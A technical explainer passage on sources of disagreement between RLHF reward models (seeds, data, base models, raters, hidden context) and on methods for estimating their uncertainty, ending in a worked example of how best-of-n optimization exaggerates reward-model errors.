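The effect of the seed also depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) scored policies, not reward models, on agreement with the Democratic Party, using three seeds for each of five training sequences and three base models. With the data held fixed, the typical standard deviation across seeds was 0.012 in the most stable case and 0.076 in the least stable. One reason, the paper suggests, is that in reinforcement learning the policy samples new responses during training, so different seeds lead to different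 responses and rewards.

### The sample of preference data

Suppose 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer to another, and two developers each collect 25 comparisons of the two kinds. The majorities in their samples will disagree 26% of the time. With 101 comparisons each, this falls to about 4%. If 90% of raters had the same preference, 25 comparisons each would almost always be enough for the majorities to agree. So chance differences between samples mostly reverse close decisions, and they shrink as the samples grow.

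Real preference datasets differ by more than chance because their mix of topics and the quality of their labels vary. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that differed only in how much each training example counted. All started from the same half-billion-parameter base model, with matched seeds, and trained on 155,577 human preferences from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). One version weighted every example equally, while the other used weights learned to lower the loss on a separate set of science, mathematics and coding pairs. On unseen pairs of that kind, reweighting reduced the loss by 15%, to 0.578.

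The equally weighted model's loss on technical answers must then have been about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 of a model that gave both responses in every pair a 50% chance, although the data contained enough information for a better model. Driss and colleagues chose the weights to help on this target, so an arbitrary change of mixture would probably have a smaller effect. They measured loss and didn't count how many rankings changed.

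Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public preference datasets while holding the training settings constant. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The evidence still bears on reward models, because rearranging the formula for the ideal policy gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + C(x)

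A policy trained by DPO has an implicit reward model, and a change in its training data changes both the policy and the reward model. The scores below are for a policy that started from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Preference dataset | Average of 14 tests | Instruction following | Science questions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.1 | 72.5 | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 80.4 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
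| ORPO | 52.1 | 71.7 | 56.9 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 71.6 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 73.9 | 54.5 | 59.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 69.9 | 45.1 | 70.7 |

The last two datasets produced almost the same average. Yet the policy trained on HelpSteer scored 9 points higher on science questions, and the one trained on Code-Preference-Pairs scored more than 11 points higher on coding. The datasets also differ in size, so their content may not explain the whole difference. The starting policy also mattered. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs lowered the Llama policy's score on science questions by 10 points, but it did not lower the score of a policy that started from Qwen 2.5 on the same test.

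Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, it gave the higher score to the response labeled as preferred in only 70 to 80% of pairs, and a second reward model led to similar conclusions. Some of the mismatches must be errors by the reward model, and others are probably near-ties, but some are likely to be wrong labels. Reward models trained on different datasets will learn different wrong labels.

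### The base model

A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of that learning survives reward-model training. They tested ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. They gave each model 54 questions, half of them versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. They had the models score words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to study values as answers, and compared the rankings.

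The first dictionary lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and for communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out the possibility that one family gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

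The averages of the two families were a moderate 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If the rankings were normally distributed, a random ranking from the family with the higher average would exceed one from the other family about 61% of the time. The difference was clearer among the top-scoring words, which matter most for optimization. Of the ten highest-scoring words in the vocabulary that the two families share, the Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, but by a smaller margin, 3.67 to 2.33.

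The second dictionary covers five moral themes. On the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the question about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher on both questions, so those results are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

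These ten models also differed in size, developer and training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion showed it in the probabilities they assigned to the words, both before and after instruction tuning.

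They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model, using the same rearranged formula that applies to DPO. The log of Llama's probability for a word divided by Gemma's is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio gives extreme values to junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p for Gemma and q for Llama:

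½(p + q)(log q − log p)

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest value of more than 85,000 vocabulary items, while "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The gap generally widened with model size, so using a larger model from the same family is unlikely to remove the difference.

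### Different base models, identical data

Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from the same two small language models, with identical settings and preference data. They used one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, and samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second. They had the models score the whole vocabulary at regular intervals during training.

In the run on 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed during training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model did the opposite, raising "families" and lowering "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through, but a gap remained. At 16 pairs per training step, the first pass over the data had not yet finished, so the models were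 still training on new pairs when the gap stopped narrowing.

Across the finished models, the amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. The Llama-based and Gemma-based models came close together only after training on roughly 100,000 pairs or more. This figure applies to two base models and one pair of values. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 pairs. In the run on 77,000 pairs, that gap didn't narrow at all.

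A large gap also remained between the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions of the Generalizable Reward Models after training on more than 630,000 pairs. These models are an imperfect test of how much data is enough to close the gap, because their developers deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

The main limitation is that the study used one-word answers. This let the researchers score every possible response without sampling, but few consequential questions have one-word answers, and a developer can't infer from a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" which of two paragraphs about a drug interaction a model would choose. Christian and colleagues point to earlier work in which answers of several words showed the same qualitative pattern. They didn't measure decision flips on ordinary responses or train policies against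 the reward models, so the effect on a finished assistant is still an inference.

Two other studies support the general finding with longer text. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models rank responses written by their own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models do. The preference data also affected this tendency, but the base model's effect remained after accounting for the data. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed policies through reinforcement learning and found that the base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects on how the policies balanced competing values than the feedback dataset or training method did.

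These leanings have a consistent direction, unlike the effects of a seed, so averaging ten Gemma-based models would not remove the Gemma leaning. Averaging ten reward models that differ only in their output layers would cancel much of the variation between them.

### The raters

To isolate the effect of the raters, a study has to show different groups the same responses. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, where 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. For each of seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they used DPO to train a separate policy on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared.

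Policies trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than policies trained on conservatives' ratings. Policies trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.7 points on the same measure. On toxicity, policies trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on men's.

Group membership explained only a small part of the disagreement. Raters gave the same response different marks in about 85% of cases. Within each group, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two samples of women could therefore also produce noticeably different models. Comparing policies trained on random halves of one group would show how much of the 3-to-5-point difference is due to group membership.

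How the developer combined the ratings also had a large effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority vote. Two developers could hire the same raters and get different models if one of them discarded the minority votes.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models' scores on controversial topics with the opinions of demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting a model to adopt a group's point of view wasn't enough to correct these problems.

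### Hidden context

A preference label records which response a rater preferred, but usually not who the rater was or what they needed. Researchers call this missing information hidden context. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a pool in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. A model trained on the combined labels favors direct answers for everyone.

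Suppose that the direct answer is 2 points better for the first group and 2 points worse for the second. Members of the first group then choose it 88% of the time, and members of the second 12% of the time. Its overall share is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576

and the single gap that fits this share is log(0.576/0.424), or 0.31. That number describes neither group. It would be equally correct for a population in which everyone slightly preferred the direct answer. Optimization makes the loss to the second group much worse. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a gap of 0.31 multiplies the odds of the direct answer by about 22, so people who want caveats will rarely get them.

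A developer whose pool had the opposite proportions would get a gap of −0.31. Both reward models would fit their data perfectly, and each would be 57.6% accurate on new labels from its own pool, but they would always choose different answers.

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on all the votes would score two responses far apart when raters unanimously prefer one, and nearly equally when raters are evenly divided. Gârbacea's claim that a reward model trained on combined preferences can't distinguish these cases is therefore too strong, though it holds when the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair. Even a model trained on all the votes can't distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones.

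### Representing the split

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response two numbers instead of one: an average quality r and a standard deviation s, which shows how much opinions of it vary. The probability that a rater prefers response 2 to response 1 is

Φ((r2 − r1)/√(s1² + s2²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. A divided vote can now mean either that the averages are close or that opinions vary widely.

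Comparisons alone can't show which. If the model multiplies every r and every s by 10, the fraction stays the same, and so does every predicted vote. Fang and colleagues prove that two additional labels per response are enough to fix both numbers. These labels, which they call anchors, record whether the response clears a low quality bar and whether it clears a high one. If z1 and z2 are the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of clearing the bars τ1 and τ2, then

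s = (τ2 − τ1)/(z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s · z1

With the bars at −1 and 1, suppose 84% of raters place a response above the low bar and 16% place it above the high one. Then z1 = 1 and z2 = −1, so r = 0 and s = 1. For a second response with figures of 69% and 31%, r is still 0 but s is 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but raters are more divided over the second.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had labeled each pair. On one of them, MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model with 3 billion parameters reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Adding the standard deviation without anchors gave 73.2%, and the three anchored versions reached 78.4% to 82.1%. Results were less consistent on a second test, PPE-P, where at least two anchored versions did worse than the Bradley–Terry model.

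The anchors in these experiments came from existing reward models and AI judges, because the datasets had no suitable human labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the information about quality that the additional judge supplied. Using these anchors also makes s harder to interpret, because the proof assumes that the comparisons and the anchors reflect the same spread of opinion, and a single judge's marks don't show how much people disagree.

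Even with human anchors, s would describe only how widely opinions vary, not who prefers what, and a bell curve poorly describes two opposed camps with nobody in between. *PAFO* (2026) takes another approach when the developer knows each rater's group. It first trains a reward model on all the data. This model tends to learn the majority's preferences. It then continues training copies of the model on the data from each minority group, which produces a set of reward models designed to disagree.

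### What more data would settle

More labels and training to completion should reduce the disagreement that comes from random seeds and small samples. Labels can also correct biases inherited from a base model, because the raters do have a preference that the reward model has failed to learn. But the labels have to cover the relevant questions, and a general dataset of 100,000 pairs may contain very few that pit freedom against love, or a short answer against a necessary warning. A smaller set of such pairs might help more, though Christian and colleagues leave targeted data to future work.

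Groups of raters sometimes disagree because one group knows more, rather than because their values conflict. Suppose that pharmacists strongly prefer the answer that warns of a drug interaction, with a reward gap of 3, while other raters slightly prefer the shorter answer without the warning, with a gap of 0.5. If 10% of the raters are pharmacists, the shorter answer wins 56% of the votes. If 40% are, it wins only 39%. Collecting more labels from the first pool would increase the reward model's confidence in the worse answer. The developer needs better-informed raters, and explaining the interaction to those who aren't pharmacists would probably change their votes.

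In a real conflict of values, both groups are well informed and still want different things, so more data makes their disagreement show up more reliably. Suppose 60% of one population prefers answer A and 60% of another prefers answer B. With 25 comparisons from each population, the sample majorities favor different answers 74% of the time. With 101 comparisons from each, they do so 96% of the time.

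Asking the raters for their reasons can resolve part of such a conflict. If some want caveats because they are making a medical decision and others want a direct answer because they are only curious, a system that knows the user's purpose can satisfy both. When one answer must serve everyone, as with a policy on how to discuss abortion, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences. The developer can't base that decision on held-out accuracy, because choosing whose labels go into the test set already gives each group a weight.

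## Estimating disagreement with ensembles and cheaper methods

The spread of an ensemble's scores can reflect only what the developer varied in training. Training many complete reward models also takes a lot of compute, and most of the substitutes that need less compute vary only a small part of one model.

### From several scores to one uncertainty

The developer has to center the scores first, because each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. Suppose three models score one answer 3, 8 and −2, and a second answer 2, 7 and −3. The standard deviation is 5 for both answers, even though all three models score the first answer exactly 1 point higher than the second. Subtracting each model's average for the two answers leaves every model with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so the standard deviation falls to 0 for both.

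Subtracting averages works for models that are already trained. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, instead centers its ensembles during training, with the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used. It describes this step as crucial and easy to overlook. The penalty controls the constants only on prompts like those in the training data, so subtraction is safer on other prompts. If the models also differ in overall scale, the developer can divide each model's centered scores by their standard deviation over a common set of prompts.

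Even after centering, the spread of a single score can mislead. Here five models score three answers to a question about a drug interaction. They disagree about how much length is worth, but agree about the warning:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with warning | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| Long, no warning | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.63 |
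| Short | 0.1 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −2.3 | −3.1 | 1.26 |
| Gap between the long answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The scores of both long answers look uncertain, but the choice between them isn't uncertain at all. The variance of a gap is

Var(r1 − r2) = Var(r1) + Var(r2) − 2 Cov(r1, r2)

and here the covariance cancels the rest. Selection and training both depend on gaps, so the spread of the gap is the quantity to estimate. Many methods ignore the covariance. *RewardUQ* puts an interval around each response's score and works out the highest and lowest preference probabilities that the two intervals allow. With intervals of two standard deviations either side, the probability that raters prefer the long answer with the warning could be anywhere from 12% to 95%, although every model in the table puts it at 62%. The theory of Banerjee and colleagues assumes that errors in different responses'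 scores are independent, which would also make this choice look uncertain. The opposite mistake is possible too. If the models that overrate one answer tend to underrate the other, the gap varies more than independence would imply.

An ensemble can also help distinguish missing evidence from disagreement among raters. If five models all give the first response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, they all predict an even split among raters. If they give 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree about what raters would choose. A single label that is 1 or 0 with equal probability has a variance of 0.25. In the second case, 0.128 of this is the variance of the five probabilities, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. The other 0.122 is the average variance that would remain if we knew which model was right. The variance of the probabilities is useful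 for choosing which pairs to label. It is less useful for predicting the effects of optimization, because reward gaps of 3 and 6 points both give probabilities above 95% but have very different effects on a policy during optimization.

### How many models it takes

The spread is itself an estimate from a small sample. If the gaps are normally distributed with variance σ² across plausible models, then (K − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution, where s² is the variance measured from K models. The relative standard error of s² is therefore √(2/(K − 1)):

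| Number of models | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error of the variance | 141% | 100% | 71% | 47% | 32% | 22% |

If five models' gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0, a 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.6 to 2.9. Narrowing it to within 10% of the estimate would take about 200 models. With only five, a developer who flags the responses with the widest spread will flag many whose estimate came out high by chance. Hahami and colleagues cite the five-model figure as a reason not to estimate anything more detailed than the variance from a small ensemble.

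With two models, s is the difference between their gaps divided by √2. About one time in five, s is less than a quarter of the true standard deviation, so close agreement between two models on a particular answer is weak evidence that other models would agree. If the two disagree, their scores don't show which one is unusual. Two models are still enough for averages over many prompts, which can show how often the pair flips, how large its cross-model regret is, and whether the two models disagree more about medicine than about wedding toasts. But these averages describe only that pair, and a third model might be much farther from both.

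Small ensembles can also miss a flip. If 20% of plausible models would reverse a choice, two models picked at random disagree about it only 32% of the time. Five models all agree 33% of the time, and ten all agree 11% of the time.

Some experiments suggest that small ensembles are enough. *POETS* (2026) used an ensemble of policies, each of which implicitly defines a reward function, and found that adding members beyond eight barely improved performance. But that result is for a whole optimization run, in which errors on individual responses can average out. Deciding whether to trust one answer requires a more precise estimate.

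### Training complete reward models

The most thorough method is to train every member in full. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied a pretrained language model for each member, gave each copy a new final layer with random starting values, and trained all the layers on preference data. They also used a form of bootstrapping, randomly giving each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, separately for each member. Each member learned from a different half of the data, so the spread between members reflected the choice of examples as well as the seed. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) resamples the data in a similar way to train three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each.

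An ensemble of K reward models requires K training runs, enough memory to hold K models, and K network passes for every response. Banerjee and colleagues took 51 hours to train one 2-billion-parameter reward model on four graphics processors, and the model occupied 9.34 GB on disk. At that rate, ten models would take 510 hours to train and occupy more than 90 GB.

Developers can vary almost anything between ensemble members, including the seed, data, labelers and base model, although many ensembles use a single base model. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that shared pretraining data limits how diverse reward models can be, so ten runs from one base model may still understate the uncertainty.

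### Varying part of one model

Another method needs much less compute because it keeps one network and trains several small output layers, called heads. The network converts the prompt and response once into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each head computes its own score from that embedding. Banerjee and colleagues added ten heads to a frozen network. The heads had 20,480 trainable parameters in total and added 7 hours of training, and the ensemble was hardly larger than a single model.

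The difficulty is keeping the heads different, since heads trained on the same embeddings and labels tend to converge. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a small network with two layers, and adds a penalty for moving a head's parameters away from their random starting values:

(λ/d) · ‖θ_k − θ_k,init‖²

Here θ_k is the parameters of head k, d is the number of those parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The heads agree where the preference data strongly favors one answer, because the data outweighs the penalty. Where the data is uninformative, each head stays near its own starting point and the heads disagree, which is what we want from an uncertainty estimate. But no head can use a distinction missing from the embedding. If z is almost the same with and without a drug warning, every head will score the two answers almost equally, and the spread will be small.

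*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on a shared network with three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. Policies trained on the lowest of the three scores reached similar gold scores with both versions, and the shared network needed one pass over the preference data instead of three. This is good evidence that heads can replace a three-member ensemble for this purpose, but weaker evidence that they estimate uncertainty well, since three complete models also estimate it poorly.

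Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a middle option between separate heads and complete models. The developer freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a small correction for each member, which then uses W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, a correction of rank 16 has 65,536 parameters instead of 4.2 million. Unlike heads, the members can learn different internal representations, while still sharing one stored copy of the base model. However, they all inherit the base model's pretraining, and scoring a response with eight adapters takes about eight passes because each adapter changes the calculation inside the network.

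Dropout needs only one trained model. It sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero, and repeating this with different selections gives a range of scores. *RewardUQ* applies dropout to a policy trained by DPO, just before the layer that predicts the next word, and computes the policy's implicit reward 20 times. Only the last layer has to run again each time, though the method also needs the reference policy's probabilities. The spread reflects how much the score depends on particular parts of the embedding. It doesn't measure how the score would change with a new training run, new data or another base model, and its size depends partly on the dropout rate the developer chooses.

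Banerjee and colleagues also estimated uncertainty by prompting Gemini and DeepSeek models for the range [a, b] of marks that a diverse population would give a text. They used the variance of a uniform distribution over that range, (b − a)²/12, as the uncertainty. This estimates rater disagreement, so collecting more labels wouldn't necessarily reduce it. Because they also defined the true reward as the midpoint of the range, their experiment could not test whether texts with wider ranges had larger errors.

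### A Bayesian linear head

One method avoids sampling members altogether. It assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the embedding, r = θᵀz, and calculates how precisely the preference data determines the weights θ. It starts from a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight, then approximates the distribution of θ after training by a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹, where

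H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. The factor w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the label, so pairs whose outcome is already nearly certain add little. *RewardUQ* leaves w out to make H cheaper to update when new labels arrive. The uncertainty of one response's score is

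u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Suppose the embedding has three features: whether the prompt is medical, how long the answer is, and whether it includes a warning. With w omitted and λ set to 1, training on 100 pairs that differ by one unit in length alone and 4 that differ by one unit in the warning alone gives an H with 1, 101 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty of the gap between two answers is then √(1/101), or 0.10, if they differ by one unit in length alone, and √(1/5), or 0.45, if they differ by one unit in the warning alone. It is larger for the warning because the model has seen far fewer comparisons that bear on it.

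Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the medical feature cancels and its entry is still 1. A single medical answer with all three features at 1 therefore has an uncertainty of 1.10, and 83% of the variance comes from a feature that can't affect any choice between answers. This is the centering problem again, and replacing z in the formula with the difference between the two responses' embeddings fixes it.

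Once the developer has computed H⁻¹, each new response takes on the order of d² operations, where d is now the length of the embedding. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, that is about 4 million multiplications, far fewer than a pass through the network needs. The method also has no sampling error from a small K. But it treats the embedding as fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about what the network should have learned to represent. An unusual answer whose embedding resembles those of familiar good answers gets a low u.

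*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same formula, but builds the matrix from the embeddings of individual responses instead of the differences between them. This measures how unfamiliar a response is. If every training response is polite, the measured uncertainty about politeness will be low, even though no comparison has shown how much politeness should affect the reward.

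### Early evidence that the spread tracks error only weakly

The estimates from all of these methods are useful only if they tend to be larger where the reward model is more wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with reward models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In their first experiment, an algorithm picked one comparison for labeling from each set of 16 unlabeled ones, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Picking the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most did not produce a more accurate reward model than picking at random, and neither did two other selection rules.

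This could have happened even with good uncertainty estimates if all the comparisons were about equally informative, so they ran a second experiment in which the true probabilities were known. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. If spread and error were jointly normal, the comparison with the larger spread in a random pair would also have the larger error 62% of the time with the best ensemble, compared with 50% by chance.

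Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They estimated that thousands of members might be enough, but thought it more promising to train several language models from scratch. They had retrained every layer of every member, although Ahmed and colleagues describe the ensemble as separate heads on a shared network. The result is therefore evidence against a method that takes much more compute than separate heads, but it covers only one task and models that are very small by current standards.

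The ensembles' average predictions were still well calibrated. When a calibrated reward model gives one answer in a pair an 80% chance of being preferred, raters prefer that answer about 80% of the time. Calibration is measured across many predictions, so it doesn't necessarily indicate which individual predictions are wrong.

### *RewardUQ*: the methods side by side

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four of the less compute-intensive methods under the same conditions: 20 heads, 8 low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 repetitions, and a Bayesian linear head. Each method started from either Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models, or Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The Qwen3 models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and the Skywork ones 0.6 to 8 billion, though adapters and dropout were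 too computationally demanding to test above 4 billion. The training datasets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork's preference data (77,000) and the data for the Tulu 3 language model (273,000). The test pairs came from RewardBench.

The study puts an interval r ± βu around each score, with β = 2 for heads and dropout and β = 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Raw values of u aren't comparable across methods. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong.

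The study combines these into one score. With a as accuracy, CT as the confident-true rate and CF as the confident-false rate, it is

CT/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF/((1 − a) + 0.2a)

Suppose a model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, is confident and right on 40%, and is confident and wrong on 5%. Its score is 0.40/0.80 − 0.05/0.40 = 0.375. A model with the same accuracy but zero-width intervals is confident about every pair and scores 0.31. At 90% accuracy, a model with zero-width intervals scores 0.62. The score depends heavily on accuracy, so a high value doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty estimates are good. *RewardUQ* first excludes settings with poor calibration, but a well-calibrated model with no uncertainty estimate at all could meet that requirement.

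The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the multiple heads after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that rely on a frozen embedding, the multiple heads and the Bayesian head, improved greatly when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from plain Qwen3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network to the task. The Skywork models raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size because the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose.

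This makes a reward model already trained for the task the natural starting point for a method that uses little compute. However, every head inherits whatever that model learned from its 26 million pairs, including any mistakes, and the spread across heads reflects only the uncertainty that remains in the final step. The benchmark can't measure this drawback.

*RewardUQ* also tested the calibration of the bounds on preference probabilities, penalizing upper bounds below the actual preference rate and lower bounds above it. In detailed results for Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, this error stayed below 0.01 for all the methods, and the calibration error of the predictions themselves stayed below 0.1. Smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 50% and were slightly overconfident about the rest. Across all settings, the bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose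 sharply for multiple heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Wide intervals can easily do well on this test, since bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error, so the results have to be considered together with the confident-true rate.

These results are more encouraging than those of Gleave and Irving, but the two studies measured different things. Two intervals can fail to overlap because u is small or because the gap between the scores is large, and a large gap alone usually indicates a correct prediction. *RewardUQ* doesn't include the gap alone as a baseline, so it's unclear how much the spread adds. It also doesn't optimize policies against the reward models, in order to test the estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning. The ranking of methods may therefore be different on responses that a policy has learned to produce for a high score.

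### Responses from an optimized policy

In a direct test of this kind, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy and a proxy reward model with 7 billion parameters each, used a 13-billion-parameter gold model as the standard, and saved the policy's responses every ten steps of reinforcement learning. On both summaries and assistant dialogues, the uncertainty from their embedding formula rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew. The spread of an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, roughly equal in total size to the proxy, tracked this gap less closely. On summaries, the spread didn't rise steadily with the gap, even with five models.

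This is better evidence for the purpose than a benchmark of ordinary responses, but it has an important weakness. During training, responses become less like the preference data and also more overrated, so almost any measure of unfamiliarity would rise along with the error. A developer could use such a measure to decide when to stop training. Deciding which of two answers to trust at a given step is harder, because the measure would have to correlate with the error among responses to the same prompt from the same stage of training. Model size also complicates the comparison with the ensemble, since each of its members was weaker than the proxy.

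*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) identifies a part of the error that a spread may not capture at all. It studies process reward models, which score a partly finished solution by the chance that the policy will go on to reach the right answer. That chance depends on which policy finishes the solution. If the training data came from policy π1 and the model now scores the work of π2, the error on a partial solution c is

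r(c) − q2(c) = [r(c) − q1(c)] + [q1(c) − q2(c)]

where q1 and q2 are the two policies' true chances of success. In experiments on visual mathematics problems, when a weak policy finished the solutions, the reward model's scores were too high on average, both on familiar kinds of problem and on new ones.

Suppose π1 would succeed 80% of the time from a certain point in a solution and π2 only 50% of the time. Three reward models trained on π1's solutions might give 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. Their standard deviation of 0.02 correctly indicates that they estimate π1's chances well, but each estimate is about 0.3 too high for π2. Training more reward models on the same data would only make the estimate of 0.80 more precise. To correct the error, the developer has to let π2 finish some solutions and record how often it succeeds.

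## How optimization makes reward models disagree more

Two reward models that nearly agree on ordinary responses can disagree sharply about the responses of a policy optimized for one of them. Part of the reason is statistical. If a system keeps whichever response model 1 scores highest, that response is probably good, but model 1 probably also overrates it. Model 2 makes somewhat different errors, so on average it scores the response lower. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model can be accurate on average over the preference data while optimization concentrates on responses that the model scores much too high.

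### A worked example

Suppose each response to a prompt has a true quality q, and two reward models score it as

r1 = q + e1 and r2 = q + e2

Quality and both errors are normally distributed with mean zero. Quality has variance τ² and is independent of the errors. Each error has variance σ², and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The system draws n independent responses and keeps the one with the highest r1.

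Let m_n be the expected maximum of n standard normal values, which is about 1.77 for n = 16. The variance of r1 is τ² + σ², so the chosen response has an expected r1 of m_n√(τ² + σ²). Errors account for σ² of that variance, and on average they account for the same share of a high score. Model 1 therefore overstates the quality of the chosen response by

[σ²/(τ² + σ²)] · m_n√(τ² + σ²) = σ²m_n/√(τ² + σ²)

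Model 2's error on the same response is on average ρ times as large, so the expected gap between the two scores is (1 − ρ) times this overstatement. With τ = σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the averages are:

| n | Model 1's score | Model 2's score | True quality | Gap between the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 | 1.15 |

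At n = 16, model 1 overrates the response by 1.25, but a developer who compares the two models' scores sees a gap of only 0.62 because model 2 overrates it too.

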